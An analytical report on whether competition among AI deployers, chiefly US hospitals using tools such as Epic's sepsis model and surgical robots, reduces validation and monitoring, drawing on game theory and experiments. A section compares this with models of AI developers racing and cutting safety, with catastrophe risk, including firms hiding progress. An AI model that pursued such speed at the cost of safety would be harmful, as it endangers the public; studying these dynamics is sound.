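# Competition among organisations that deploy AI, and its effect on validation and monitoring

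## Deployers, adoption races and diligence

A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or software firm, that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in its own work, and a developer is the organisation that built the system. Deployers compete for patients, customers and contracts. In an adoption race, a deployer takes up a new tool sooner than it otherwise would because a rival has it or may soon have it. The worry is that a deployer in a hurry will skimp on diligence, which consists of validation (checks before relying on a tool) and monitoring (checks while the tool is in use). Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, whose rivalry economists have studied for more than forty years.

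A tool for detecting sepsis shows how the developer's role differs from the deployer's. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and it is a leading cause of death among US hospital patients. The US company Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which hospitals keep patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a rebuilt version in 2022. The model uses the patient's record to produce a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic, the developer, chose the statistical method and the inputs. The hospital, as deployer, decides whether nurses and doctors see the score, what score triggers an alert, and how staff respond. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals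 used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The better-known worry is a race between developers, in which the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models each cut safety testing to release first. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concentrates on risks from such models. A race between deployers involves thousands of organisations, and it can cause harm even when the developer tested its product carefully, because a tool that worked elsewhere may fail on a particular hospital's patients.

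### What diligence consists of

Local validation means testing a tool on the deployer's own data and patients. The argument for doing this with Epic's first sepsis model came from the University of Michigan's hospital, where Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own estimates ran from 0.77 to 0.83, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. At Michigan the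 model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Part of the gap in AUC probably came from definitions, since Epic had identified sepsis by the treatment patients received. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so a high score could reflect what a doctor had already concluded.

A sepsis model's results at one hospital do not carry over to the next. Epic's old model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The new version, which each hospital can retrain on its own past records, is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, while the old version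 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's setting. The test also left out about 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises against using the score that early.

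A deployer can learn such things before the tool affects anyone's care. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did so with the new version, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024, scoring every adult patient and storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training and 0.85 under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

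Silent testing is much easier before adoption than after it. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues already depended on sepsis alerts for daily care, so they could not switch them off to compare the two versions. The researchers therefore had to evaluate the new model while its alerts were in use. Those alerts may have influenced when doctors ordered the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new version, which reassured the researchers somewhat.

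Validation also covers bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. Wong and colleagues split their results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that accuracy mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. At Mass General Brigham the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. Many hospitals have too few cases for this kind of audit. Mass General Brigham, with nine hospitals, recorded only 36 sepsis cases among patients it classed as multiracial or other, and its two smallest rural-type facilities (critical access hospitals) recorded 102 cases between them in five and a half months. A small hospital working alone might need years to collect enough cases to compare groups.

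Alerts also burden staff. Because sepsis is rare, even a model with a high AUC produces mostly false alarms. In the four-system study, staff would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who went on to develop sepsis within twelve hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours cuts their number considerably, but doesn't make any individual alert more likely to be right. Dutta and colleagues found that at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 21% of all encounters would set off an alert, and staff would have to assess about nine patients for each true case.

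A tool's accuracy and the burden it places on staff can both change after a hospital has checked them, a problem called drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of patients in hospital was 35% lower three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case than three weeks before it, while daily sepsis alerts were 43% higher, up from 953 to 1,363. Cancelled operations had left a sicker group of patients on the wards, which explains some of the rise, and the study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Drift that causes missed alerts may draw no complaints. At the University of Pennsylvania, doctors relied on a model to prompt conversations with cancer patients about end-of-life care. During the pandemic, the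 model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting death and failed hundreds of times to give the prompt, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. A routine check found the fault. Monitoring is also of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, includes explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a tool among the elements of sound governance.

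Deployers bear most of the cost of this work. Stanford's hospital system needed eight to ten months and 115 staff hours to audit two models for fairness and reliability, its chief data scientist told KFF Health News. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vendor's bill leaves out validation, monitoring and oversight. It cites one academic health system that needed a ten-person team to support an ambient scribe (software that records a visit and drafts the doctor's note) for some 2,400 clinicians. It is often unclear who is responsible for the checking. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people who work on AI in health care and concluded that hospitals define monitoring poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it. Radiologists interviewed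 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mostly wanted the vendor and hospital to share the task, and some wondered whether the vendor ought to pay for feedback that improves its product.

Robert Califf, while head of the US Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The sepsis studies suggest this was too strong, at least for large academic systems with their own data scientists, but he may have been close to right about ordinary hospitals.

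### How hospitals compete

US hospitals have often competed on things other than price, because insured patients pay little of the bill, so a lower price attracts few of them. Patients also have trouble judging clinical quality, and a doctor often chooses the hospital for them.

*The impact of hospital market structure on patient volume* (Robinson and Luft, 1985) explains how doctors influence what hospitals buy. A community doctor admits patients to a hospital, uses its operating rooms and diagnostic machines at little cost, and bills the patients separately. In return, the hospital gets its beds filled. These doctors gain from every additional service and bear almost none of its expense, so they want more services than the hospital's managers do. Where several hospitals are within reach, doctors can threaten, openly or not, to take their patients elsewhere. A hospital with no others nearby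 can more easily refuse their demands. Hospitals with many competitors nearby therefore court doctors with parking, office space and, at much greater expense, up-to-date equipment.

Patients and referring doctors may also treat new technology as a proxy for quality, as Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (2021) argue in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, a study of surgical robots. A hospital that buys a robot can gain patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, which enlarges the market, or it can take patients from other hospitals, which economists call business stealing. Business stealing rewards the buyer even if the robot doesn't improve anyone's health.

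A careful validation sends no comparable signal, because patients and referring doctors cannot see it. They cannot see some AI tools either, which weakens the analogy with scanners and robots. A sepsis score inside the EHR, for example, is invisible to patients and most outside doctors, so it can hardly attract them. An ambient scribe, which spares doctors paperwork, is much closer to the amenities that Robinson and Luft had in mind.

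The medical arms race hypothesis holds that competing hospitals buy more expensive technology than the benefit to patients justifies. The classic evidence comes from Robinson and Luft's studies in the 1980s. Their 1985 paper used 1972 data on 5,013 US hospitals. They counted each hospital's neighbours within 15 miles, reasoning that doctors who visit patients daily will not travel much further. They then compared costs, controlling for factors including hospital size, teaching role, local wages and a rough measure of patient mix. Compared with isolated hospitals, costs were 6% higher at hospitals with one neighbour, 9% higher at those with two to four, and 20 to 21% higher at those with more than ten. In *Competition and the cost of hospital care, 1972 to 1982*, Robinson and Luft (1987) used data on 5,732 hospitals and found that the pattern held a decade later, with costs per admission 26%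 higher in the most crowded markets.

These cost differences do not by themselves show that hospitals bought wasteful technology. Robinson and Luft recognised that rivalry might improve care, but also that it might worsen care because hospitals that duplicate a service each treat fewer patients and get less practice. Dranove, Shanley and Simon (1992), in *Is Hospital Competition Wasteful?*, made the more basic objection that places with many hospitals also have many patients, and a large population can support specialised services that a small town cannot. Once they allowed for market size, their Californian data gave the hypothesis only minimal support. How hospitals are paid also matters. In Robinson and Luft's period, insurers largely reimbursed whatever a hospital spent. A literature review by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, finds the strongest support for the hypothesis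 before the mid-1980s, after which Medicare's fixed payments and insurers' bargaining made it harder for hospitals to pass on extravagant spending.

### From rivalry to harm

Extending this hypothesis from equipment to AI, and from spending to safety, depends on four claims: rivalry speeds adoption, faster adoption means less checking, less checking causes harm, and some measure can interrupt this sequence.

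One sign that rivalry speeds adoption would be hospitals buying a tool sooner when a neighbour has bought it than similar hospitals whose neighbours have not. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because neighbouring hospitals share patients, sales representatives and state rules, and Epic's customers learn of a new model at about the same time. They might all adopt it together without considering one another. The claim would fail if, among hospitals of equal size with equal numbers of suitable patients, those with no competitors nearby adopted as early as those with many.

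Even if rivalry hastens adoption, hospitals may not check less as a result, because when to buy a model and how much to check it are separate decisions. A hospital can buy a model in its first month and still run it silently for half a year, and one that waits five years can switch it on untested. Slowness is also no proof of care. More than 100 organisations were still running Epic's old sepsis model four years after the Michigan result, and haste does not explain why they kept it.

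Rivalry could reduce checking because an audit takes months, a rival may go live in the meantime, and patients do not choose hospitals for their audits. Price competition could also reduce checking without changing the adoption date, if a hospital cuts staff whose work outsiders never see. But a hospital with rivals also risks losing patients if a tool fails publicly, and cities with many hospitals tend to have the large academic ones that employ data scientists. The unclear responsibilities that Owens and colleagues describe, and the expense Stanford faced, would exist just as much in a town with one hospital, so a low rate of checking is not in itself evidence about competition. A better test would compare local validations, weeks of silent testing and frequency of monitoring at hospitals with the same tool and similar budgets but different numbers of rivals. If these were equal, the claim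 that rivalry reduces checking would fail, even if rivalry had sped up the purchases.

Skipping a check does not always lead to harm either. The new sepsis model performed in four health systems about as well as Epic had said it would (0.82 to 0.92, against Epic's 0.83 to 0.86), so a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have been roughly right about overall accuracy, though quite possibly wrong about the threshold. The harm from a poor model depends on how staff use it. Doctors lose time even when they ignore its false alerts, and they may miss a dying patient if they trust it when it gives no alert. If a tool works, checking it first delays its benefit to patients. The best evidence would compare patients' outcomes, such as deaths or delayed treatment, in hospitals that did and did not validate a tool. There is not even good evidence on whether using Epic's model saves lives. Dutta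 and colleagues know of only one study suggesting a benefit, a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias.

Governments and insurers can use several measures, including state permits for large investments, payment that depends on taking part in a study, and validation shared between hospitals. A measure succeeds if checking increases or harm falls where it applies, but not in comparable places where it does not. Slower purchasing alone would not count as success, because if hospitals skip validation for lack of staff, a year's delay would not give them the staff. A requirement to validate could protect patients even if competition did not cause the neglect.

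## Economic models and laboratory experiments

Economists have modelled races to adopt new technology since the early 1980s. In most of their models, a firm chooses only when to adopt, not how carefully. These models can therefore help assess whether rivalry speeds adoption, but assessing whether it reduces checking requires a model in which validation takes time or money and a rival may skip it.

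### How rivalry changes the date of adoption

In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) studied two identical firms that learn of a cost-cutting innovation at the same time. A firm that adopts early earns more, partly at its rival's expense, but waiting may reduce the cost of buying the technology and adjusting to it. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the start, so neither can respond to what the other does.

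As an invented example, suppose each of two firms earns 10 a year before either adopts. A firm that adopts alone earns 14 while its rival earns 9.5, and once both have adopted each earns 11. The first adopter then gains 4 a year (14 against 10) and the second only 1.5 (11 against 9.5). Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this literature, gives the general condition that adoption must be worth more to the first firm than to the second.

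A firm should put off adoption while delay saves more than the technology would earn. If k(t) is the cost of adopting at date t and r is the interest rate, delay saves r × k(t) in interest plus the fall in the cost itself. Suppose the cost starts at 100 and falls continuously at 15% a year, with interest at 5%. Delay then saves 20 a year at first. One firm adopts after 10.7 years, when the saving has dropped to 4 a year, and the other adopts after 17.3 years, when it has dropped to 1.5. The firms are identical and know everything about the technology, yet they adopt more than six years apart. In a companion paper, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum showed that firms still adopt in sequence when there are infinitely many of them.

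In this example the firm that adopts first does better over its lifetime, and only its rival's commitment protects that advantage. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) removes the commitment, so each firm can watch the other and react at once. If one firm plans to adopt in year 10.7, the other does better by going slightly earlier, and the first then does better by going earlier still. This stops when leading is worth no more than following, which is year 5.4 with these numbers. Economists call this preemption, meaning that a firm adopts early enough to keep a rival from getting the advantage of being first. The leader now pays 44 for the technology instead of the 20 it would have paid in year 10.7, and the extra cost uses up the whole gain from leading. The second firm still adopts in year 17.3.

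Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date, and neither gains by adopting sooner. Suppose the firm left behind earns 8 instead of 9.5. It would now follow in year 12.6, so a leader that adopted in year 10.7 would be alone for less than two years, which is too short to pay for the early purchase. Both firms do better by waiting until year 20. An early race is still possible, because each firm will rush to adopt if it believes the other is about to.

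The reason organisations wait may matter for AI. Hospitals that buy the same model from the same EHR vendor can copy one another quickly, which shortens any lead. An organisation has much more reason to be first with a tool that a rival would take years to match.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that preemption equalises gains between two firms, but not in general among more than two. Evidence from real markets is thin, and Hoppe found few studies with an explicit link to the theory. One that fits it, on American newspapers in the 1960s, found that in towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy offset presses. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that rivals' adoption mattered. Schmidt-Dengler's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2006) estimated a timing game on hospitals' purchases of MRI scanners and attributed most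 of the effect of competition to business stealing and only a small share to preemption.

### Reasons to let others go first

*Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability* (Jensen, 1982) models a firm that does not know whether an innovation will be profitable. The firm begins with a guess and receives one free piece of news in each period. Suppose it initially thinks the odds are even, and that the chance of good news is 80% if the innovation is profitable and 40% if it is not. Three pieces of good news raise its confidence to 89%, but two pieces of good news and one of bad raise it only to 57%. The firm does better to wait until its confidence reaches a threshold, and then it adopts.

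*Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology* (McCardle, 1985) adds a cost for information, which brings the model closer to local validation. The firm now adopts the technology when its estimate of profitability rises above an upper threshold, gives up when the estimate falls below a lower one, and pays for more information in between. Because information costs money, the firm stops short of certainty, so even a manager who makes no mistakes will sometimes adopt an unprofitable technology. By the same reasoning, a hospital that launches a poor tool after a modest check has not necessarily been hasty.

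In *Uncertainty, Competition, and the Adoption of New Technology*, Mamer and McCardle (1987) found that a firm becomes less likely to adopt an innovation when it expects more competition from a rival's substitute product, presumably because the innovation is worth less in a shared market. Hoppe notes, however, that firms in this model gather their information instantly. The model therefore leaves out the main reason to fear that rivalry reduces checking, which is that a firm can lose its place while it is still gathering information.

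Hoppe's model combines racing and learning. The first adoption shows both firms whether the technology works, so the second firm never adopts one that fails. If success is likely, the firms race as Fudenberg and Tirole described. Below a certain probability of success, the firm that adopts second does better, so each would prefer the other to go first. A small fall in the probability of success can therefore leave both firms better off by ending the race.

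A firm can also gain by waiting when the technology itself is improving. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms choosing when to turn a steadily improving technology into a product. Depending on conditions, either the firms race, or one enters early with a low-quality product while the other develops a better one and earns more over its lifetime. The second outcome occurs in the paper's worked example when customers differ widely in how much they value quality. Similarly, a hospital that waited for the rebuilt version of Epic's sepsis model got a more accurate tool than the early buyers had. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) bears more directly on diligence. It models a researcher who has privately made a breakthrough and must decide how long to develop the idea before publishing, knowing that someone else may publish first.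 Delay improves the work, so the threat of a rival can affect quality as well as timing.

A hospital that waits can learn from early adopters whether an AI tool is worth considering, but it still has to test the tool on its own patients, because a tool's accuracy and the right alert setting differ between hospitals.

### Two hospitals and a validation

None of the timing models above includes a separate decision about how much to check. The following example, with invented numbers, adds one. Two hospitals of equal size each earn 10 and are about to introduce the same AI tool. Each can either validate the tool first, which costs c = 1 and delays the launch, or launch it untested. A hospital that launches while its rival is still validating takes s = 3 from the rival. If both launch at the same time, neither takes anything from the other. A hospital that launches untested also has an expected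 loss of h = 2 from legal claims, repairs and lost reputation.

| | Hospital B validates | Hospital B launches untested |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A validates** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 6, B gets 11 |
| **Hospital A launches untested** | A gets 11, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

Hospital A does better by launching untested, whatever B does. If B validates, A gets 11 rather than the 9 it would get by validating, and if B launches untested, A gets 8 rather than 6. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. B is in the same position, so both launch untested and get 8 each, although both would get 9 if they validated.

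More generally, if the rival validates, a hospital gets 10 + s − h by launching untested and 10 − c by validating. If the rival launches untested, it gets 10 − h by doing the same and 10 − s − c by validating. In both cases, launching untested gives the higher payoff whenever h is less than s + c. If both hospitals launch untested, they are worse off than if both had validated whenever h is greater than c, because each suffers harm of h to save a smaller cost.

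If c is 1 and s is 3, competition changes the outcome only when h is between 1 and 4. The width of this range equals s. If h is above 4, both hospitals validate despite competing. If h is below 1, neither would validate even without a rival, because the check costs more than the trouble it prevents. A tool that attracts no patients, such as a sepsis score that outsiders never see, has an s close to zero, so this kind of competition has almost no effect on whether hospitals validate it.

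The example so far counts only the hospitals' own losses. Suppose an untested launch also causes expected harm e to patients that the hospital does not pay for. This harm does not affect the hospital's choice, but validation is worth its cost to hospitals and patients combined whenever h + e is greater than c. If e is 4, the two untested launches cause 12 of expected harm in total and save 2 in validation costs. A hospital with no competitor can also skip worthwhile validation. If h were 0.5, it would skip a check costing 1 that would prevent 4.5 of expected harm, 4 of it to patients.

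Since hospitals skip validation when h is less than s + c, a regulator or insurer can encourage validation by raising h, lowering s or lowering c. They can raise h by making the hospital bear more of the harm, for example through liability. In the example, h must rise from 2 to above 4, which would happen if the hospital had to pay for more than half of e. Permits and conditional payment can lower s by making it less profitable to be first. In the example, s must fall from 3 to below 1.

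Lowering the cost of validation, c, for example by sharing validations between hospitals, is the weakest measure against a race. With h at 2 and s at 3, c would have to fall below −1. Hospitals would therefore launch untested even if validation were free, and someone would have to pay them more than 1 to validate. Whenever s is larger than h, cheaper validation alone cannot end the race. It works well when hospitals skip validation because it costs too much, whether or not they have rivals. It also helps more if validation becomes faster, because a shorter delay gives rivals less time to take patients and so reduces s.

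The example simplifies the arithmetic by assuming that a hospital can adopt a tool early only by skipping the check, but that link between rushing and checking less needs evidence. If a hospital can validate a tool sooner, or buy it early and run it silently, without losing patients to rivals, competition gives it no reason to check less.

The hospitals in the example also choose only once, whereas real ones compete for years. Suppose each validates until the other launches untested, then launches untested itself in every later year. A hospital that launches untested first earns 11 instead of 9 that year, and 8 instead of 9 in every later year. It gains nothing overall if it values each year's earnings at least two-thirds as much as the previous year's. But this arrangement works only if each hospital can tell whether the other has validated, and outsiders mostly cannot see a hospital's checks.

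The example also treats h as fixed. A hospital with rivals nearby may lose more patients after a public failure than one without, and if competition raises h by more than s, it encourages checking. The example doesn't let a hospital decline the tool or learn from the other's launch, either. Jensen (1992), in *Innovation Adoption and Welfare under Uncertainty*, allowed firms not to adopt and found that rivalry can lead to too much adoption or too little. Two firms may both adopt a promising innovation even though their combined expected profit would be higher if only one did. Both may decline an innovation that will probably fail, even though society would gain if one of them tried it.

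### Comparison with races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race between AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

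The result depends on how much capability can vary between teams, how many teams there are, and how much each minds another team's success, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, the equilibrium safety level is the maximum capability divided by the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, meaning that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster.

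Enmity plays much the same role here as s does in the hospital example, since both measure what an organisation loses when a rival gets ahead. The harm is quite different, however. In the developer race, only the winning team's safety matters, and one disaster ruins everyone. Hospitals can all launch, and each untested launch harms that hospital's own patients. A hospital that comes second loses only some of its patients, and may even gain patients if its rival's system fails. The high risks that Armstrong and colleagues calculate for developers therefore do not apply to hospitals.

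Later models of developer races let firms respond to one another over time. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the main kind of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, the firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, as in the hospital example with repeated play, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, and depends on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams take greater risks when they know their own or one another's capabilities, but they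 modelled a single choice, so teams could not respond to a rival's recklessness.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a model of adoption timing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI as broadly capable as a person. Under some conditions, both firms in the model deploy as early as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and a larger catastrophe does not deter them. Two of the proposed remedies work like measures described above. Private liability raises the cost of unsafe deployment, as a higher h does, and sharing the prize between firms makes being first less profitable, as a lower s does.

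### Experiments with races and contests

Models of this kind assume that people work out their best choice and make it, but players in laboratory experiments often don't. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 centipede experiment, two players took turns deciding whether to stop and claim the larger share of a growing pot. In theory, the first player should stop at once, but only 37 of 662 games ended that way. If hospital managers behave like these players, the extreme preemption in Fudenberg and Tirole's model may be uncommon. Hendricks's *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* gives a theoretical reason to expect the same. In that model, firms that are unsure of a rival's abilities always gain something by delaying adoption.

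Other experiments have tested how people take risks in contests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews this work, including Nieken and Sliwka's 2010 tournament experiment, and reports that people often take greater risks when doing so improves their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The results also vary with the contest's rules, gender, and whether a person has won or lost before. Zizzo ran a repeated patent race in 2002, but experiments in which a risky choice both speeds progress and adds to the player's own danger are rare.

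Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main statistical analysis. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player 1 step forward and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

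The winner of the race could still lose everything in a "setback". The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% cap therefore faced a 30% risk. Players who lost the race faced no such risk and kept what they had earned in each round.

These rules make a little Unsafe play very profitable. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each ends with 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it, even under the 90% cap, and can expect about 99 units in total. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each under the 10% cap, about 27 under the 60% cap and about 7 under the 90% cap. Under the 10% cap, they therefore do slightly better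 than two who always choose Safe, much as skipping validation does the hospitals no harm when h is below c.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before they collected the data, and the results supported none of them. They expected less Unsafe play under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but players in both groups chose Unsafe in 56% of decisions after the first round. They also expected participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

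The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had not matched their original model. Its players chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions, and direct comparisons showed that this was statistically significantly more often than in either of the other two groups. But these players took part later and came from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

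The paper's title refers to findings from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data. The clearest is that, in a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. This link stayed positive when they added more variables, but it was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the kind of analysis they had preregistered, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

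The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this tendency was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a player who was further ahead was, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. All the variables together explained only a small part of the variation in players' choices.

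The rival's last move may not have caused the response, either. A player's earlier choices also influence what the rival does, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the links as causal. Still, haste could plausibly spread through copying, even if nobody enjoys taking risks. To see whether copying alone could produce the results, the researchers simulated a population of players who imitate more successful ones. With the cap at 10%, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60%, those who opened with Unsafe and then copied the rival did best, and at 90%, those who opened with Safe and then copied did.

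Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game and extended it to races of three to five players. Adding players did not consistently raise or lower Unsafe play across models. The models' choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules differently, and some models recalled the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race. These results are weak evidence of how people would behave in a larger race, and weaker evidence of how hospitals would behave.

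Every participant in the human experiment had one rival and the same prize for winning. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so their results cannot show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one, or with five rivals than with one. To test the effect of competition, an experiment could assign some players to develop alone or vary the size of the prize, which corresponds to s in the hospital example.

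The game also defined Unsafe development as faster. Players could not buy a technology early and then test it slowly, or spend more money to test it quickly, so their choices cannot show whether people in a hurry test less when they could move fast and still test. The harm also fell only on the player, and only if that player won, whereas an untested hospital tool can hurt patients whether or not it attracts new ones. People might be more careful if their choices could injure someone else, or less careful if they would not be harmed themselves.

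Each player also saw the rival's last move on the screen before choosing again. Hospital managers can see that a competitor has launched a tool, but they usually can't see how thoroughly it was tested. If they copy what they see, rivalry could spread early launches among hospitals that can only guess how much the others have checked. The experiment cannot show whether hospitals behave this way, because its players were online volunteers playing for a few pounds, while a hospital decides through committees, under legal duties and over months. Evidence of how hospitals behave has to come from their own purchases and tests.

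## Statistical studies of hospitals buying new technology

Most statistical tests of whether hospitals buy technology because their rivals have it are about surgical robots. The surgeon sits at a console and steers robotic arms, which work inside the patient through small incisions. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot in July 2000. Intuitive Surgical merged with its one major competitor in 2003 and was still the only seller of surgical robots in the US in 2015.

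A surgical robot costs about $2 million, and each operation with it costs the hospital 13% more, on average, than ordinary keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon holds the instruments. Even so, Horn and colleagues report that more than half of the US hospitals that treat cancer patients had bought one by 2015. Surgeons have since started using the robot for other operations. Its use in gallbladder removal grew more than sixfold between 2018 and 2025, according to the health data company Truveta's *Rising use of robotic-assisted surgery in hysterectomy, cholecystectomy, and inguinal hernia repair* (2026).

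The robot suits a test of rivalry because hospitals had few other reasons to buy it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65, pays the same for a robotic operation as for keyhole surgery, and randomised trials have found no clear advantage for prostate cancer patients. In most states the price was too low to require a state permit. But a robot did offer a sign of quality that patients could see, and hospitals advertised theirs heavily.

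The robot may still have helped some patients avoid open surgery. Before it arrived, surgeons usually removed the prostate through a large incision, because the gland is hard to reach with keyhole instruments. The American College of Surgeons' *Lack of access to robotics is associated with higher open surgery rates* covers five kinds of operation. Surgeons used open surgery in 43% of procedures in US regions without a robot and 19% in regions with one. The gap was smaller, but still present, when the researchers compared similar regions.

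### Neighbours' purchases

Li, Gail and colleagues (2014), in *Are hospitals “keeping up with the Joneses”?*, studied 554 hospitals in seven states that performed prostatectomies. By the end of 2008, 134 of them (24%) owned a surgical robot. A hospital without a robot had 1.71 times the odds of buying one if its nearest neighbour already had one, after adjusting for the number of beds, teaching status, urban location and the number of operations performed. For example, a hospital that otherwise had a 5% chance of buying a robot in a given year would have about an 8% chance if its neighbour had one. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.07 (almost no difference) to 2.72.

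The result also depends on what counts as a neighbour. In an earlier conference version, Li, Gail and colleagues (2013) tried other definitions, including groups of nearby hospitals, and got similar results only in some cases. They called the effect modest.

The neighbour bought first, which fits imitation. But the four adjustments leave out much that neighbouring hospitals share, such as the wealth of their patients and the local supply of surgeons. If one sales representative works through a city a hospital at a time, the second purchase will follow the first even if neither hospital influences the other.

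Barbash, Friedman and colleagues (2014), in *Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical technology in US hospitals*, used data from 2005 to 2009 and a broader measure, the proportion of other hospitals in the area that already had a robot. Hospitals were more likely to buy a robot where this proportion was higher. The statistical evidence was much stronger for two other factors, having more than 300 beds and being a teaching hospital. The study has the same weakness as Li and colleagues', because an area with many willing buyers will have both many owners and many new purchases.

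*Testing the Medical Arms Race Hypothesis* (Kibler, 2017), a doctoral thesis, found the opposite in Florida. Its statistical model lets each hospital's choice depend on those of the hospitals around it. A hospital was less likely to operate a robot when its neighbours operated one. Kibler's explanation is that each additional robot in an area makes the next one less profitable.

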